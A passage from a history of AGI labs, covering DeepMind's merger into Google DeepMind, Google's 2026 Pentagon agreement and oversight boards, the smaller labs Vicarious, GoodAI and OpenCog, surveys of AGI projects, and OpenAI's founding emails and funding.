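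The founders pressed for firm oversight terms too late. In January 2014 several buyers wanted DeepMind, and its owners could have insisted on named board members and a list of the board's powers before they signed. They settled for a board whose details would be decided later. By the time Project Mario began, the founders were employees asking DeepMind's new owner to give up control it had already paid for, and the plan to walk out was the only serious pressure they could apply.

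### The merger with Google Brain

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, which made Google look slow. In April 2023 Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a separate research group that Google had built up since 2011, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind. According to BestHub's *Google Merges DeepMind and Google Brain into Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff in a message that he wanted them to work faster, make decisions more simply and concentrate on the work with the greatest impact. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep learning team, would chair a new scientific committee to oversee the direction of research.

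Hassabis gained a great deal from the merger, which put him in charge of nearly all of Google's advanced AI research, with Google's computers behind it. But it also ended any realistic prospect of DeepMind separating from Google. Before 2023 Alphabet could have let DeepMind go and still had Google Brain. Afterwards the combined unit built Gemini, the family of models on which Google's chatbot, search features and cloud services depend. In a message to staff in August 2026, Hassabis described the lab as "the AI engine room of Google".

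The merger also made the weapons condition much more expensive for Google to keep. In 2014 the condition covered a small research lab with nothing to sell. Once DeepMind was building Google's main commercial models, a ban on military uses of its technology would have kept Google's best AI out of a large and growing market.

### What became of the weapons promise

For some years Google had seemed to be extending the promise. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. The company then published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The same year DeepMind and its three founders signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack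 targets without human control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, organised the pledge.

Because Google had written its principles alone, it could change them without anyone else's agreement. On 4 February 2025 it published a post, co-written by Hassabis, that announced new principles without the list of banned applications. The company would now judge whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweighed its foreseeable harms. Hassabis later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Turner finds this impossible to reconcile with the deletion, and he is right that the two approaches work differently. A list rules out applications before anyone offers a contract, while weighing benefits against harms leaves the decision to managers who already know what the contract is worth.

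In July 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of related documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff that runs on Gemini. It had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million a day six months later, according to *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026).

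In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic clashed with the department over how the military could use its models, and was designated a supply-chain risk. Google signed an agreement for classified work on 27 April. A Pentagon official and Google both confirmed the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and Google said it had amended its existing contract.

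The full text of the agreement is not public. The best account of its terms is a report by the technology news site The Information, which Reuters summarised in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that, without "appropriate human oversight and control", the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions, and Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) notes that OpenAI, by contrast, says it kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms.

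The clause on weapons and surveillance gives Google very little. It says "should not", which critics of the deal say creates no legal obligation. Even a binding version would allow autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Pentagon can revise that directive. Google also might not find out about a breach, because the work is classified.

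Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. It said in a statement printed in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) that it was proud to belong to a broad group of companies that support national security. Hassabis has told employees that a leading technology company should work with democratically elected governments. There is a good case for this view, since voters can remove a government and most people would not want a company's managers to decide how their country defends itself. The Pentagon also had other suppliers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) lists Google as one of eight companies in the classified-network agreements the department announced on 1 May.

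Turner replies that a company can work with a democratic government and still refuse particular uses. It could supply AI for missile defence, for example, but not for choosing human targets without supervision. He notes in Google's favour that it withdrew from bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its internal checks do sometimes stop a project. They work less well for an agreement that permits every lawful use, because reviewers can't weigh the harms of uses that nobody has described to them.

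More than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. In May 2026 Fortune reported that DeepMind's British staff had voted to unionise over military contracts. In June the world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed a campaign for more oversight of how governments use Google's AI and cloud services. Such a campaign can embarrass Google's management, but its supporters can't easily outvote Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin, who hold about half of the votes at Alphabet.

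Other employees resigned. The research engineer Sofia Liguori left over present military contracts rather than a future AI catastrophe, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left the same month, considered Google's oversight too weak both for classified military work and for the safe development of superintelligence. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of my work"; Wang Zhicheng, 2026) reports his views from a BBC interview.

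*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026), a commentary on the affair, calls it a cautionary tale, because Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. Whether Google has broken the condition depends on its wording, which is not public. Turner describes it as a ban on all military use, which GenAI.mil would plainly break. If it covered only weapons and surveillance, outsiders can't tell whether Google has broken it, because nobody has published a record of how the Pentagon uses Gemini on classified networks. Either way, Google has given up the right to stop the uses it once ruled out.

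### Would an independent board have done better?

Hassabis no longer believes in the independent oversight structures he spent years asking for. Turner quotes his prediction that in a crisis an oversight board "probably wouldn't do the right thing". He now puts more faith in trust between the people involved, and in taking part when they make decisions.

Events at OpenAI gave Hassabis some support. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had full legal authority, dismissed the chief executive and within days had to take him back. Hassabis could also point to his own career. He reportedly turned down a joint venture with OpenAI in about 2019, and a project to use DeepMind's AI for financial trading ended after exploratory talks with the investment firm BlackRock. He had that freedom because Google valued him, not because an independent board had given it to him.

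DeepMind's history is much weaker evidence for his view. The safety board met once, the health reviewers could only publish reports, and the Project Mario board was never created. Google never let an independent body block anything in practice. This shows that Google would not give such a body power, but not how one would have behaved in a crisis. Turner adds that Hassabis came to prefer personal trust only after Pichai had refused the alternative. Turner also argues that a person who takes part in decisions faces the same pressure as a board, and has colleagues, shares and a reputation to lose as well.

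The Pentagon deal was a fair test of how much someone can achieve from inside a company. Hassabis ran the unit that built the model, had signed the 2018 pledge and had made a ban on weapons a condition of selling his company in 2014. As far as anyone outside can tell, the agreement contains no binding limit of that kind. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Turner campaigned against the deal and lost, so he is not a neutral witness, but the reported terms support his main point.

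Turner proposed a more modest kind of oversight. He drafted 25 pages of rules for a review body with seven seats, two of them for Google's cloud business, which would want the contracts. The body could delay a deal by ten days at most. Pichai could overrule it, but an annual report to all of Google's AI staff would have to disclose that he had. Turner sent the plan to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people assess it. Turner never received their verdict. The body could not have stopped a determined chief executive, but it would have made the decision harder to take quietly. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat, and he says that Google never announced it internally.

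A board modelled on Project Mario would have had more power, but it might still have given way. The Pentagon had just shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company that refused, and any threat to Alphabet would also have put pressure on a lab that depended on its money. Anthropic's refusal shows that an AI company can refuse and keep operating, but its leaders made that decision themselves, so it is poor evidence that formal structures determine whether a company refuses.

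Personal influence also ends when the person moves on. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would give up day-to-day management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Pichai and Hassabis write in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the lab's new head, Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since Peers reports in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day.

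Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signatory of the 2018 pledge, left at the same time. He is starting a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. He said that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that don't serve purely financial interests (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply the computing power, so his company too will depend partly on Google.

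Hassabis now wants oversight to come from outside the companies. In July 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government to govern the developers of the most advanced models, patterned on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Project Mario failed because it needed the permission of DeepMind's owner, which a government regulator would not need. But the regulator would belong to the same government that had just insisted on using AI for any lawful purpose, so it might be a better check on Google than on the Pentagon.

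In his August message Hassabis also told staff that AGI felt "close at hand". If the agreement Hodson described is still in force, the board it provides for may soon have AGI to control, but Google has never said who would sit on the board.

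## Vicarious, GoodAI and OpenCog, smaller labs with the same aim

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) that at least 70 projects were trying to build AGI in 2017. Most had only a handful of staff. Vicarious in San Francisco, GoodAI in Prague and the open-source project OpenCog were larger, and their founders disagreed with DeepMind, and with one another, about what kind of program would work and who should control it. None of them became nearly as influential as DeepMind. That wasn't obvious at the time, because by the start of 2015 Vicarious had raised about as much money as DeepMind had in all its years of independence, some of it from the same people.

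### Vicarious and its roots in Numenta

Vicarious grew out of Numenta, a Californian company that tried to copy the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles sight, language and reasoning. Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the handheld-computer company Palm, started Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George, an engineer from Stanford. Hawkins believed the neocortex uses much the same procedure for everything. If so, working out that procedure would provide the core of a general intelligence. Numenta's design, called hierarchical temporal memory, arranged many copies of a simple unit in layers. The lower units learned small patterns that tend to follow one another in time, and the higher units learned larger patterns made up of the smaller ones.

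Hawkins didn't share the fears of the people around the Singularity Institute. Fitzgerald and colleagues quote him saying in 2015, "I don't see machine intelligence posing any threat to humanity." He thought failing to build it might be more dangerous, since humanity's survival could depend on what intelligent machines did for energy, medicine and space travel.

George left in 2010 to found Vicarious with Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur who had worked at Founders Fund, Thiel's venture firm. In *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, Phoenix told High (2016) that their goal was a program that, given everything a person sees, hears and feels from birth to adulthood, would acquire the same concepts and abilities. Unlike Legg and Hutter's formula, this definition specifies a human level. It also limits how much the program may learn from, so a machine that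 needed a thousand lifetimes of examples would not meet it.

Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were early backers. Vicarious raised another $40 million in March 2014. The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014) lists Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher among the investors, and PCR's *Facebook CEO invests in software that ‘thinks and learns like a human’* (2014) adds Thiel and Moskovitz. Fortune (2015) put the total raised at $70 million by January 2015, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had joined by 2016. VCDir's directory profile *Scott Phoenix* says that the company eventually raised about $250 million.

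Musk explained his investment in a CNBC interview in June 2014. BGR's *Elon Musk* reports that he liked to "keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" because he thought it might be dangerous. According to The Verge's account of the interview, reproduced in *Elon Musk is worried that AI research could produce a real-life Terminator* (Payne, 2014), he wanted a good vantage point rather than a financial return. He had given the same reason for buying shares in DeepMind. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI.

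Vicarious was a flexible purpose corporation, a legal form that California introduced in 2012. The form protects directors who pursue a stated social purpose even when it costs shareholders money, but the public cannot force them to do so. Phoenix told High that Vicarious put social good ahead of its investors' returns. The company said little of substance in public about safety. On its website, it promised "high standards of industrial safety" and said that it would deal with safety issues as it developed its products. Any maker of factory robots might make the same promises, and Vicarious was by then planning to make its money from robots.

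### Breaking CAPTCHAs with a few clean letters

Vicarious's best-known result was software that could read CAPTCHAs, the squashed and overlapping letters that websites ask visitors to type to prove they are human. The company had the software in 2013, and George and colleagues published the method in *Science* as *A generative vision model that trains with high data efficiency* (2017).

Their program, a recursive cortical network, models how letters produce images and works backwards from an image to the letters that probably produced it. It learns each letter from a few clean examples and stores the shape as a set of short pieces of outline. Each piece can shift a little if its neighbours shift with it, so the program still recognises an A that leans or stretches. It treats the outline separately from the colour or texture that fills it.

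When it gets a CAPTCHA, the program first proposes every letter that might be there, including false ones made from parts of two neighbours. It then searches for the combination of letters that best accounts for all the lines. For example, it may find both a W and a V in the same strokes. If the W accounts for all of them, the program drops the V. It therefore recognises the letters and works out where one stops and the next begins in a single calculation.

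A news report linked by GI-Radar gives the success rates as 66.6% on Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% on BotDetect, 57.4% on Yahoo's version and 57.1% on PayPal's. People manage 87.4% on reCAPTCHA, according to Inside Science. These figures are for whole strings. To get two out of three eight-letter strings right, a program must read each letter correctly about 95% of the time. Researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve it more than 1% of the time, because the program can keep trying. Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* adds that tuning the system to one style could raise its accuracy to 90%.

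Vicarious wanted machines to learn as people do, so the amount of training data mattered more to it than the scores. Its program needed only five undistorted examples of each character to read reCAPTCHAs. George's team estimated that the best rival networks would need a training set 50,000 times larger, made of real CAPTCHAs. On a separate test of reading text in photographs, the program beat deep neural networks with 1/300 of the training data.

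The advantage didn't last. *Accurate, Data-Efficient, Unconstrained Text Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes an ordinary deep network that learned from 500 reCAPTCHA images in Vicarious's own collection and was tested on another 5,000. It was 20% better than Vicarious's program and beat the human score, although it had the harder task of telling capitals from small letters. The comparison isn't quite even, because the network trained on real CAPTCHAs with their answers, while Vicarious's program had learned its letters from clean examples. But if a standard network could manage with only 500 training images, there was much less reason to build a special design modelled on the brain.

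Vicarious also worked on the transfer of learning, which DeepMind's Atari system had lacked. Its Schema Networks, published in 2017, learned rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when a ball hits a wall, and could apply them when the game changed. According to *The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023), a review of research on machines that learn in this way, the company's researchers reported faster learning and better transfer than two standard methods, both from DeepMind. However, they gave their program a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw image, which made its task easier.

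In 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, bought Vicarious, whose legal form did not prevent the sale. The robotics staff joined Intrinsic, and the researchers, including George, went to DeepMind, the Alphabet lab that Google had bought in 2014. Phoenix became a partner at the investment firm 50Y.

### GoodAI and the prize for avoiding a race

Marek Rosa, a game developer in Prague, founded GoodAI in January 2014 and funded it himself after the success of his game *Space Engineers*. By 2018 the game had sold more than 2.5 million copies and GoodAI had twenty researchers. Because the lab had no outside investors, nobody could force Rosa to sell it or release a product, but it could grow only as fast as his own money allowed.

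His stated aim was to develop safe general AI "as fast as possible", to help humanity and understand the universe. GoodAI also said that building AGI was not a race. A lab can believe both, since it may want the benefits soon without caring who delivers them. But a lab trying to go as fast as possible will find it hard to spend an extra year on testing. GoodAI did have a dedicated safety team, which was unusual for a lab of its size.

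GoodAI favoured gradual learning, in which a system uses its existing skills to learn new ones more quickly. It also ran an AI Roadmap Institute, which studied possible paths to general AI. In February 2017 GoodAI launched the General AI Challenge, a series of public competitions whose first round was about gradual learning. GoodAI's *Round results* explains that each entrant's program exchanged bytes with a training environment, which sent it questions and feedback. The jury was interested in how efficiently a program learned unfamiliar tasks rather than how well it performed familiar ones. Nobody won, but Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, announced that four finalists, one of them a former astronaut, would share $7,000 for their efforts.

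In the second round, from January to May 2018, GoodAI asked for ways to avoid a race to AGI. GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race* warns that developers might neglect safety to put the technology to use sooner, and that a small group might keep the benefits for itself. Entrants could send in policies, analyses of the companies and governments involved, models of how a race would develop, or better ways of thinking about the problem. People from 41 countries registered, and GoodAI received 59 entries.

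The judges scored each shortlisted entry from 0 to 3 on five criteria: likely impact, practicality, acceptance by the people affected, ethics and novelty. One test of acceptance was whether companies and governments would publicly pledge to follow the idea. It would have been just as useful to ask whether they would keep the pledge once that became expensive, as keeping Google's promise about weapons later did.

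Six entries shared $15,000. Three of them won $3,000 each:

- Kesavan Athimoolam, a freelancer working on brain-inspired AGI, wrote about mitigating the problems of a race.
- Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger classified proposals for making AI safe worldwide.
- Ehrik Aldana offered a theory of when countries will cooperate on AI, based on the benefits and harms they expect, their ability to develop it and how they think the gains will be distributed.

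The runners-up won $2,000 each. David Klimek wrote a framework for managing the risks of AGI, Gordon Worley argued for self-regulation, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers.

Under either self-regulation or a guild, a developer who refuses to join can move faster than the members who follow the rules. FINRA, the self-regulating body for American stockbrokers that Hassabis took as a model in 2026, works partly because brokers who deal with the public have to join it and a government agency supervises it. In 2018, AI companies didn't have to join any such body, and no government agency supervised one.

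The judges decided that no entry was a complete and robust answer. Rosa (2018), in *Solving the AI Race finalists*, said that a later round would probably test how robust the solutions were. The prize money was too small to buy much research, but it brought prize-winners together with officials, academics and investors at a conference in Prague that August. Rosa's biography now lists his main interests as a sequel to *Space Engineers*, the software behind it, and autonomous agents for game characters and swarms of drones. He still describes GoodAI as a company he founded to develop AGI.

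### OpenCog, SingularityNET and the case for decentralised AGI

Ben Goertzel, who had popularised the term AGI, thought that no single company should own the technology. His OpenCog project published its code so that anyone could use or improve it. OpenCog combined several kinds of AI, including logical reasoning and learning from data, around a shared store of knowledge, so that one method could help when another got stuck. The project had contributors in several countries, including China and Ethiopia, but giving away its code didn't bring in money for researchers or computers.

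In 2017 Goertzel launched SingularityNET, an online marketplace where developers could sell the services of their AI programs and the programs could use one another's. It ran on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that no single company controls. VentureBeat reported that the marketplace was built on OpenCog. Goertzel hoped that the programs, working together, would eventually form a general intelligence.

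SingularityNET paid for this by selling a digital currency, the AGI token. The public sale in December 2017 took less than a minute and brought the total raised to $36 million. The company had capped individual contributions after demand reached $361 million, according to the announcement that FinSMEs (2017) printed. Buyers could spend the tokens on AI services but received no shares in a company. After the sale, Goertzel depended less on paying customers than he had at Novamente. He wrote on his website that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". However, the sale came at the height of a boom in digital currencies, so the demand for tokens is poor evidence that buyers thought the AI was promising.

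According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, Goertzel argued for open development because he didn't want AGI controlled by large corporations, which he thought tend to concentrate wealth and push government policy in their own favour. OpenAI's founders had made a similar case for spreading AI widely in 2015. But Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, warned that if everyone had the same code, the race to build AGI first would become closer and more dangerous.

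A model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2016) helps show why both arguments have some merit. In the model, teams choose how many safety precautions to take while competing to finish first. The risk of disaster rises when there are more teams, when each cares more about winning, and when their abilities are closer together. Close competition is dangerous because skipping a few precautions can decide who wins. Open code raises the risk by letting more teams take part and helping weaker ones catch up, but it may also lower the risk, because people who share a project may care less about whose AGI comes first. In an industry of rival companies, the first effect seems likely to be larger, because a company can use public code without sharing anything in return.

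One difficulty with a decentralised marketplace, Fitzgerald and colleagues note, is that anyone can open an account, including military personnel. If a dangerous system emerged from many programs on many owners' computers, it would also be hard to find anyone with the authority and the means to switch it off. OpenCog's answer was that its AGI should behave more ethically than any human being. Its developers said that detailed work on the system's goals had given them no reason to doubt this, but they had no AGI to test it on. By 2020 they had begun work on a new version of OpenCog called Hyperon, and SingularityNET was still using OpenCog's technology.

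### Counting the projects

Most of what outsiders know about the other AGI projects comes from two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, and a second survey by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found 72 in 2020. For the second survey, they also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found many small projects that the first had missed. They revised the 2017 total to 70, which means the number of projects had hardly grown.

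The survey included projects that were working towards AGI and had shown some public sign of activity in the previous three years. It used their websites, papers and press coverage to sort them by their goals and attention to safety, among other things.

| | Active in 2017 (revised) | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 70 | 72 |
| **Stated goals** (a project can have several) | | |
| Benefiting humanity | 33 | 38 |
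| Advancing knowledge | 28 | 26 |
| Profit | 4 | 3 |
| **Safety** | | |
| Active work or support | 16 | 18 |
| Acknowledges the issue only | 11 | 12 |
| Dismisses it | 4 | 4 |
| No clear public position | 39 | 38 |

Companies usually said they wanted to benefit humanity, while university projects usually said they wanted to advance knowledge and were less likely to work on safety. The 2020 count included only explicit statements, so it listed profit as a goal for just three projects, although 45 belonged to companies. The figures are therefore better evidence of what labs thought they should tell the public than of why their owners funded them.

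The safety figures need even more caution. Vicarious was counted as active on safety because of its website. So were Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small company that called its AI trustworthy and reliable, and Susaro, whose founder dismissed a whole class of AI doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. The same category included DeepMind and OpenAI, which were publishing research together on how to make AI do what people want. Eighteen is therefore a generous count of the projects doing serious safety work in public. Some of the 38 with no clear position may have been doing such work privately, but it's hard to see why many would have kept it secret.

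The surveys are better evidence that safety was a minority interest than that any particular lab was careful. They also couldn't show which projects were likely to succeed, and they weren't a good guide to who was making progress towards AGI, because they left out deep-learning groups that didn't say they were building it. There were too many of these groups to examine one by one. One of them was Google Brain, whose researchers had helped in 2017 to invent the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

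### Why the smaller labs fell behind

Size is part of the explanation. In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues classed 53 of the 72 projects as small or small to medium, with about fifteen full-time staff at most. GoodAI, OpenCog and SingularityNET had medium-sized teams of roughly fifteen to thirty each, and Vicarious was a little larger. Only four projects were large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based attempts to simulate the brain (Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project).

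Money alone can't explain the difference, though. Vicarious raised as much as DeepMind early on and still fell behind. The European Commission had committed about $1 billion over ten years to the Human Brain Project, which had to reorganise after long criticism from other scientists and did not lead to AGI.

The choice of method probably mattered more. Numenta, Vicarious and OpenCog put much of their effort into designing the right structure for a mind, so that it could learn from little data or combine different kinds of reasoning. DeepMind and OpenAI relied more on general neural networks that kept improving with more data and computing power. Learning from five examples is a great advantage when examples are scarce, but for many tasks they were plentiful, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and the internet supplies an enormous amount of text.

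That approach favoured labs with a rich partner. Google supplied DeepMind's computers from 2014, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Rosa couldn't match that by selling computer games, and a $36 million token sale would have covered only a few weeks of DeepMind's spending at its 2018 rate. No one tested the smaller labs' designs on the same scale, so the labs' failure to keep up doesn't prove that the designs were wrong.

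## The founding of OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind, 2015 to 2018

Of the labs that set out to build AGI after DeepMind in the 2010s, only OpenAI caught up with DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders meant it as a rival from the start. Their private emails are public because Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gathers messages released in the case or in OpenAI's blog posts. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises the exhibits that became public in the first days of the trial, in April 2026. The messages are frank, but each side picked ones that helped its case, so the record has gaps.

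### Altman's case for a new lab

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator (YC), wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought "the answer is almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", the same model Hassabis had in mind for DeepMind. The project would hire many of the fifty or so best researchers and pay them like start-up employees, and a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

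Altman's argument depends on five claims, the last of which he left unstated:

1. Nobody can stop people from developing AI.
2. Google will probably get there first unless someone else does.
3. The world would be better off if someone else did.
4. A new nonprofit could recruit enough of the best researchers to beat Google.
5. Competing with Google would not itself make the outcome worse.

Altman was probably right that nobody could stop AI for good, since many countries had the necessary researchers and computers. But his conclusion depends on the stronger claim that nobody could slow AI down or regulate it enough to matter, and he doesn't seem to have believed that. He promised that the lab would support all regulation. In June he also mentioned a public letter about regulation, which he wanted to hold back until the lab was running. A campaign for regulation in 2015 might have failed, but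 far fewer companies had money at stake then than do today.

Google was the obvious favourite, because it owned both DeepMind and Google Brain and could outbid almost anyone for researchers. It was much less clear how soon it might succeed. In February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a true general intelligence would pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. But if every AGI lab follows that rule, each will think it is further behind than it is and hurry to catch up.

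In his email, Altman gave no reason to think that someone else would do better than Google. Musk's reason was that he thought Larry Page was too relaxed about the dangers, and Google's later refusal to give DeepMind an independent board somewhat supports his view. However, "someone other than Google" could as easily be careless as careful, and DeepMind's founders had been worrying about AGI for years. A new lab would also have to stay more trustworthy than Google once it had similar technology and a similar need for money.

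Altman was right that a new lab could attract excellent researchers, even at lower pay. But he underestimated the cost of the computers they would need, and by 2017 that cost had become the lab's main problem.

The unstated claim, that competition would do no harm, is the most doubtful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a new lab close behind Google would raise the risk of disaster. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder and former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, gave a partial answer in March 2016. He suggested that many AI agents of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This would work only if defending against an AI is about as easy as attacking with one, and if the agents do what their owners want. His argument also favors several developers finishing at about the same time, whereas Altman wanted one lab to finish first.

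### The June plan and the "second key"

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The goal was to build general AI first and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people had AI seemed the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". The lab would start with seven to ten people in a spare YC building in Mountain View.

A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, who had also backed Vicarious. The researchers would receive shares in YC's start-ups, so their wealth wouldn't depend on what they built. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

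The pay scheme was a sensible way to remove one reason for releasing a system too early. The governance was less impressive, because five rich men would have chosen themselves to decide what was good for the world, and nobody outside the group could have overruled them. DeepMind's founders had at least promised Google's managers and some outsiders a say.

In October Altman proposed a Safety Board, which he called the "second key" because researchers would need its approval to release anything that could be dangerous. He and Musk would be the first two members, and three others might join over the following year. Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that later went in the wrong direction.

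By 20 November the plan was for the lab's ordinary board of directors to approve any release of technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the directors' consent and that researchers' contracts would mention the rule. The directors would be Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. Sutskever was one of the two students who had formed a company with Geoffrey Hinton, which Google bought in the 2012 auction.

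On paper this was stronger than Google's safety board, which had no known power to delay anything. But the people responsible for the lab's success would also decide whether its work was too dangerous, and insiders would hold three of the five seats. The rule also covered only releases, though an unreleased system can still do harm, for example if someone steals it or it escapes control during testing. None of the exhibits Field describes shows whether the clause reached the final bylaws.

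The wording of OpenAI's original legal purpose is also uncertain. Field summarizes the purpose in the articles of incorporation, filed on 8 December 2015, as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But according to a January 2026 court order, reproduced by FindLaw, the founders set up a nonprofit to "provide funding for research, development" and related work. The exhibit Field summarizes may therefore be a later version of the articles.

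### "Freemind" and the launch

Musk's first idea for a name was "Freemind". He told Altman that it suggested intelligence anyone could use, and contrasted it with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". (In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its owner power over everyone else.) Altman proposed "Axon", or a name related to the computer pioneer Alan Turing.

OpenAI differed less from DeepMind than its name implied. The June plan was to build the first general AI and let five people settle the hard questions about its use, which was fairly close to Hassabis's idea of a single project acting for humanity. A lab also can't promise to make all its work freely available if it may withhold dangerous systems. Three weeks after the launch, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI, and Musk agreed.

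Musk was also undecided about the legal form. In one November email he wanted an independent charity that would keep any surplus in reserve. In another he thought an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. A decade later, each side in the lawsuit could quote the email that supported its case.

OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company. It aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a financial return. The donors it named included Musk, Altman, Brockman, Peter Thiel and Reid Hoffman. Musk and Thiel had both invested in DeepMind, and Hoffman had attended the meeting of Google's safety board at SpaceX in August.

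That morning Altman had written to Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and that DeepMind's people had been cornering researchers at the field's main conference. Altman wanted to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. The next day OpenAI raised the pay of each member of the founding team from $175,000 to $275,000. In return it asked them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers.

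The story of DeepMind trying to poach OpenAI's researchers is one-sided, since it comes from a message sent to get Musk to approve more money. Brockman's notes on pay from February 2016 suggest that other companies were a greater threat. Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year. The only DeepMind offer Brockman listed was $250,000 in total to John Schulman, less than OpenAI was by then paying its founding team in salary alone. Researchers who turned down four times their salary must have cared about the mission, or expected it to lead to something more valuable later.

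### The billion dollars

OpenAI said at its launch that its backers had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Musk proposed that figure. Brockman had been working with $100 million, but Musk told him on 22 November that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. Musk wrote that the commitment was real and that he would cover whatever others didn't provide.

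Musk gave less than a twentieth of it. He wrote on social media in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million, but OpenAI said in March 2024 that he had given less than $45 million. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025) reports a judge's figure of over $44 million, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) gives $38 million. The $38 million figure may leave out some of his support. According to TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, he kept paying until 2020 for office space that OpenAI shared with Neuralink, his brain-implant company.

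OpenAI says other donors gave more than $90 million. The nonprofit therefore raised roughly $135 million, about an eighth of the sum announced. That would have covered a little over two months of DeepMind's spending at its 2018 rate. Musk's side has said his $38 million was about 60% of OpenAI's early funding, which fits OpenAI's figures if most of the other money arrived after he stopped giving.

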